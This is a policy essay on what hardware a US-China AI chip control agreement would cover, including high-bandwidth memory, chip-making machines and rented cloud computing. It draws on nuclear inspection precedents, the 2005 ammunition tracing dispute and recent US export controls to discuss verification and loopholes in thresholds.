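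For these two governments, the legal form would probably matter less than the quality of the checks. A treaty would normally need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, which could take years or never happen. A political agreement could start sooner, though a later president could abandon it more easily. If either side cheated, the other would probably respond by building more AI capacity, whether or not the cheating broke international law.

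A political agreement can also include strict verification. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a formal treaty, but it extended inspections to more types of facility and set up a monitored channel for nuclear imports. But the deal could build on a legally binding inspection agreement that Iran already had, and no such agreement exists for chips. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, which shows how fragile a political agreement can be.

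Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The United States and China could begin similarly, with each declaring one civilian data center and letting the other check a random sample of the chips there. Neither would learn how many chips the other had in total, but their engineers would find out whether they could trust a chip's identifier without seeing what the chip was used for.

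## Which hardware would states leave out of an AI chip agreement?

States would probably leave out power supplies, cooling equipment and most consumer chips, and exempt military data centers or check them lightly. They would argue longest about memory, the machines that make chips, and computing power rented across borders. Governments have not agreed on a mandate for such a negotiation, so the best evidence comes from the exclusion of ammunition from the International Tracing Instrument in 2005 and from how export rules treat the same hardware.

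### What a working AI cluster needs

A cluster is a group of processors that work together on one task. Each processor needs a constant supply of data, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Without HBM, a fast processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to American export controls from a Washington research institute, lists ordinary memory at 25 gigabytes per second and modern HBM at 3.35 terabytes per second, more than 130 times as fast.

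The processors also need networking equipment, because training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of them and constantly combining their results. Server boards hold the processors and connect them to power and the network. The building that houses them needs transformers and cooling.

Some of these parts would be much easier to control than others. According to CSIS, three companies supplied the world's HBM in 2023: SK Hynix (53 percent of the market), Samsung (38 percent) and Micron (9 percent). By comparison, Belfield notes that each dual-use good on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many companies make pumps and transformers, and most of the buyers have nothing to do with AI.

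The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines "AI hardware" broadly enough to include networking, power and cooling equipment, but its duties to register hardware and report transfers apply to chips. This seems sensible because inspectors can measure a data center's electricity use without a serial number on every transformer.

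### Other chips, chip-making machines and rented computing

Gaming computers contain processors that can also run AI models. A rule covering all of them would affect millions of households, and governments would probably get complaints like those they get from gun owners. The draft treaty avoids this by covering clusters instead of single chips, and only clusters with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data center chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Belfield's proposed agreement would cover only state-of-the-art chips. That list would be shorter, but last year's best chips could drop off it while still useful.

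Military chips are the same as civilian ones, so the difficulty is getting inspectors access to them. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because that could make verification much harder. The draft treaty allows lighter checks for data centers that are in such facilities anyway, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. It also acknowledges that states might see unequal treatment as unfair.

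The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors check former missile factories from outside. They could weigh vehicles leaving the sites and X-ray some of them, but could not enter. Inspectors outside a military data center could similarly measure its power use and watch deliveries, though they might not learn what the chips inside were doing.

Chip-making machines raise a different problem because they last longer than chips. A shipment of chips adds to a country's AI capacity for a few years, but a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, can help produce chips for much longer. Under the draft treaty, chip sales between parties would therefore be presumed approved, but the executive council would have to agree to each transfer of chip-making equipment. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so the United States could block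 every machine that China wanted to import. China would be very unlikely to accept this without getting something substantial in return.

Rented computing power does not physically cross a border. For nearly twenty years, the United States did not count providing cloud computing power as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed course with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips going to an overseas data center that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

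The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as 15,824 units. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s, or 47 times the draft treaty's limit for a cluster.

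### Five questions from the ammunition case

The dispute over ammunition suggests five questions about each item. Does the mandate name it? Can manufacturers mark each unit at a reasonable cost? Is there a marking standard? Have experts prepared workable rules? Does a powerful state oppose including it? There is no mandate yet, so the table shows whether the words "AI chips" would cover the item. The entries on opposition are forecasts, based mostly on export control disputes.

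| Item | Covered by "AI chips"? | Cheap to mark? | Marking standard | Expert groundwork | Likely opponents | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Only inside a finished chip | Yes, few makers | Makers' own codes | Good: US rules define controlled types | China, if the rule limits its purchases | Covered through the chip |
| Networking equipment | No | Switches yes, cables less so | Makers' own codes | Some: studies of connection limits | None obvious | Described in a register, not tracked |
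| Boards, power, cooling | No | Yes, but many makers | Makers' own codes | Little | None obvious | Left out |
| Consumer and older chips | Unclear | No, too many owners | Makers' own codes | Some: performance thresholds | States with many private owners | Left out below a threshold |
| Military chips | Yes | Yes | Same as civilian chips | Some: lighter checks | United States and China | Exempted or lightly checked |
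| Chip-making machines | No | Yes, few and expensive | Makers' own codes | Good: export control lists | China, and the Netherlands if others impose the rule | Separate talks |
| Rented computing | No | Nothing to mark, but providers keep accounts | None | Some: the US rule of 2026 | China and cloud companies | Postponed, or large customers only |

Marking costs would be a much smaller obstacle than they were for cartridges, because most of these items are expensive and already carry a maker's serial number. The wording of the mandate could matter more. If it mentioned only "AI chips", a government could refuse to discuss machines or rented computing, as opponents of ammunition rules refused to discuss ammunition in 2005.

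None of this hardware has a common international marking standard, but that matters less for chipmaking machines than for memory. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates advanced lithography, sells hundreds of machines a year and installs them itself, so its sales records might be enough to account for them all. Memory makers produce far more units, so inspectors would find it easier to count the finished processors that contain the memory.

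### The closest counterpart to ammunition

For a data center, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is more like a rifle's barrel than its ammunition. Fighters use up ammunition and have to replace it. A processor is of little use without memory, but HBM stays in the package and works for about as long as the processor does. An embargo on memory would therefore leave existing clusters running. It would instead hurt chip factories, which need new stacks for every processor they make. CSIS reported that Huawei's best AI processors still depended on memory from Samsung when the United States restricted HBM sales to China in 2024.

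Servicing for chip-making machines is a closer match. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, says that the lithography machines used to print logic chips need constant maintenance by the engineers who build them. It argues that without this servicing, the machines Huawei relies on could become obsolete within a few years. Supporters of ammunition rules made nearly the same argument in 2004, that when it is too late to stop the equipment itself, states should control what keeps it working. FDD Action was campaigning for a bill to end this servicing, so its estimate may be optimistic. Chinese engineers could also learn to do some of the work.

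Servicing is also easier to control than ammunition. Traffickers can move cartridges through several countries after the factory sells them, but an ASML engineer knows whose machine needs repair. A government wouldn't need marks or tracing requests to find out who received the service.

Data centers also use spare parts such as fans and power supplies, but too many companies make them for an embargo to work well. Broken AI chips could matter more, because a repair shop might recover memory from one and use it in another. The draft treaty bans the salvage or resale of parts from decommissioned chips without permission, which would cut off a small, unrecorded supply.

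Rented computing is most like ammunition in that customers use up the hours they buy on someone else's chips and have to buy more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot get the chips themselves. A country with few chips of its own would depend on rented computing.

Rented computing is easier to stop than ammunition, provided the cloud company knows who the customer really is. The company keeps the chips and can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas an arms dealer cannot recall cartridges it has sold. But a customer that rents 5,000 chips for three months and trains a model still has the model after the cloud company closes the account.

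An AI chip falls between a rifle and a cartridge, because it is durable but its owner will probably want to replace it after a few years.

### Export controls already reach beyond the chip

The United States already regulates several of the items in the table, which is the best evidence against a narrow agreement. In 2024 it banned sales to China of HBM2E, a type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) then several years old, and of more advanced versions. HBM still had its own entry on the American control list in November 2026. The United States also controls many chipmaking machines, including some made abroad with American technology.

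American officials stressed cost and practicality in the ammunition talks, but the November rule on rented computing is neither simple nor cheap to follow. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds together the capacity of data centers that operate as a unit, and it applies when a data center takes on Chinese customers long after buying the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that customers should not be able to use remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments. (The US government now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) When the government thought an omission helped China, it was willing to make companies bear the cost of closing it.

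American lawmakers want to go further. The MATCH Act, which its sponsors hoped in early December to attach to the defense package, covers chip-making equipment "and components therefor" (U.S. Congress, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) says that the bill would stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" technology they cannot build themselves and would close loopholes for servicing.

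A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would clarify the government's authority over cloud computing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that the House had passed the bill, after an earlier House-passed version stalled in the Senate, but that industry groups and foreign governments had objections. Even supporters disagree about its scope. IAPS, an AI research institute, considers the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow in its policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

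This shows that a powerful state can regulate complicated items when it wants to, but it is weaker evidence that the same state would accept equal limits on its own companies' memory, machines and cloud customers. The ammunition rule that the United States rejected in 2005 would have applied to American manufacturers and dealers too.

The exceptions follow American interests as well. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses products or videos for users, on the grounds that they are less of a security threat. But a data center could also use the same chips to train a language model, so someone would have to check what the customer was running. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the United States has had a policy of selling China the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, which increases China's supply of the hardware that other rules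 are meant to limit.

Allies have objected to the controls on chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act would extend American rules to their equipment if they did not align their own within 150 days. According to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), the Dutch trade minister told parliament that his country "will not have its policies dictated to it". People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise". Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and have an interest in publicizing a quarrel between allies, but they were quoting public statements by named ministers. The Dutch also have a commercial motive. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at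 risk.

The Dutch mainly object to having the rule imposed on them. In 2023, the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of ASML's most advanced machines of the type the bill targets. The American controls of 2024 then offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that aligned their own rules, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Negotiators who want an agreement to cover such machines would therefore do well to involve, from the start, the countries that make them.

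Bargaining within a single legislature can also remove items. The MATCH Act originally had a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which carve tiny channels into very cold silicon, but an amendment removed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. If the sponsors of a bill aimed at a rival had to give up an item, negotiators dealing with that rival would probably have to give up several.

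### How slightly weaker chips could defeat an agreement

A badly chosen threshold could do more damage than leaving out memory or machines. Suppose the United States and China each agree to own no more than 5 billion units of processing performance, and the agreement counts only chips rated at 5,000 units or more. One country declares a million chips rated at exactly 5,000, which uses up its allowance. It then buys another million from a manufacturer that has designed a chip rated at 4,900, and the agreement counts none of them.

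The second million chips add 4.9 billion units, so the country has 98 percent more capacity than the agreement allows. It hasn't broken any rule, and the factory has no duty to report the weaker model. Even if connecting so many chips wasted a fifth of the extra capacity, the country would still be 78 percent over the limit.

Something similar happened under the American export controls of October 2022, which restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data at more than 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections, which it could legally sell in China. According to CSIS, the rule's designers also underestimated how much a buyer could achieve with many weaker chips.

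In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection-speed test, lowered the performance threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. It took a year to close the gap, acting alone and without needing a rival's consent.

Lowering the threshold makes this kind of evasion more expensive but doesn't end it. With a limit of 1,600, the country in the example could buy chips rated at 1,590, but it would need about 3.1 million of them to add the same capacity. It would have to pay for more boards, cables and electricity, and it would need larger buildings, which would be easier to spot.

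A limit on clusters works better. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, an owner could connect 51 of the chips rated at 4,900, but a 52nd would bring the cluster under the agreement. To keep a million of these chips outside the agreement, an owner would need more than 19,600 separate clusters. The draft also counts chips in different places as one cluster if they have fast connections or work on the same task.

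Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training could weaken this rule by letting many modest data centers work together, perhaps with about 5,000 chips each. They also cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, so a limit that was strict when states signed the agreement could soon be too loose.

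The example also explains why some omissions are more harmful than others. Memory, boards and cooling equipment are useful for AI only alongside processors, so an agreement that counts only the processors still limits what anyone can do with the other equipment. Leaving out slightly weaker processors would be more harmful, because they can replace the ones that the agreement counts.

### Naming components and keeping the list current

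The simplest remedy is to name the disputed items in the mandate. It could cover AI chips, the memory made for them, the equipment for manufacturing them and remote access to them. Opponents could then no longer argue, as opponents of ammunition rules did, that these items fall outside the mandate. Naming an item would not guarantee a strict rule on it, and each one would give some government a reason to oppose the talks. If negotiators had to keep the list short, they should leave out power and cooling first.

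Technical lists belong in annexes, where states can change them without renegotiating the main text. The draft treaty leaves the precise definition of an AI chip and the full list of chip-making machines to annexes. The tracing negotiators ran out of time for theirs, so a group of experts should have a first version ready before talks on chips begin. The experts could start from the export control lists, which already contain detailed definitions. China would probably object to copying an American list, but its own experts could propose changes.

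The procedure for updating an annex matters as much as its contents. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the size limit for clusters immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and any council member could veto it. A member that benefited from a loophole could therefore prevent it from being closed for more than 30 days.

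One alternative is to let a change take effect unless a set number of states object, which is how governments update many rules on safety at sea. But the United States and China would be reluctant to give up their vetoes. They might more easily agree to cover every data center processor, including models that did not yet exist, and exempt only those on an agreed list. A new chip rated at 4,900 would then be covered from its first day and stay covered unless both governments agreed to exempt it. Manufacturers would dislike having to wait for exemptions, so the two governments would need to decide quickly on chips that were obviously harmless.

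States could also add the hardest items later. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect, and a treaty signed in 1974 capped their size. Baker describes how nuclear inspections began with research reactors and gradually expanded to all of a state's nuclear facilities. An agreement that began with civilian data centers could add rented computing or military sites once inspectors had shown they could protect secrets. But at the rate of progress that Scher and Thiergart cite, an eleven-year delay like the one between those two test ban treaties would make almost any limit on computing power obsolete.
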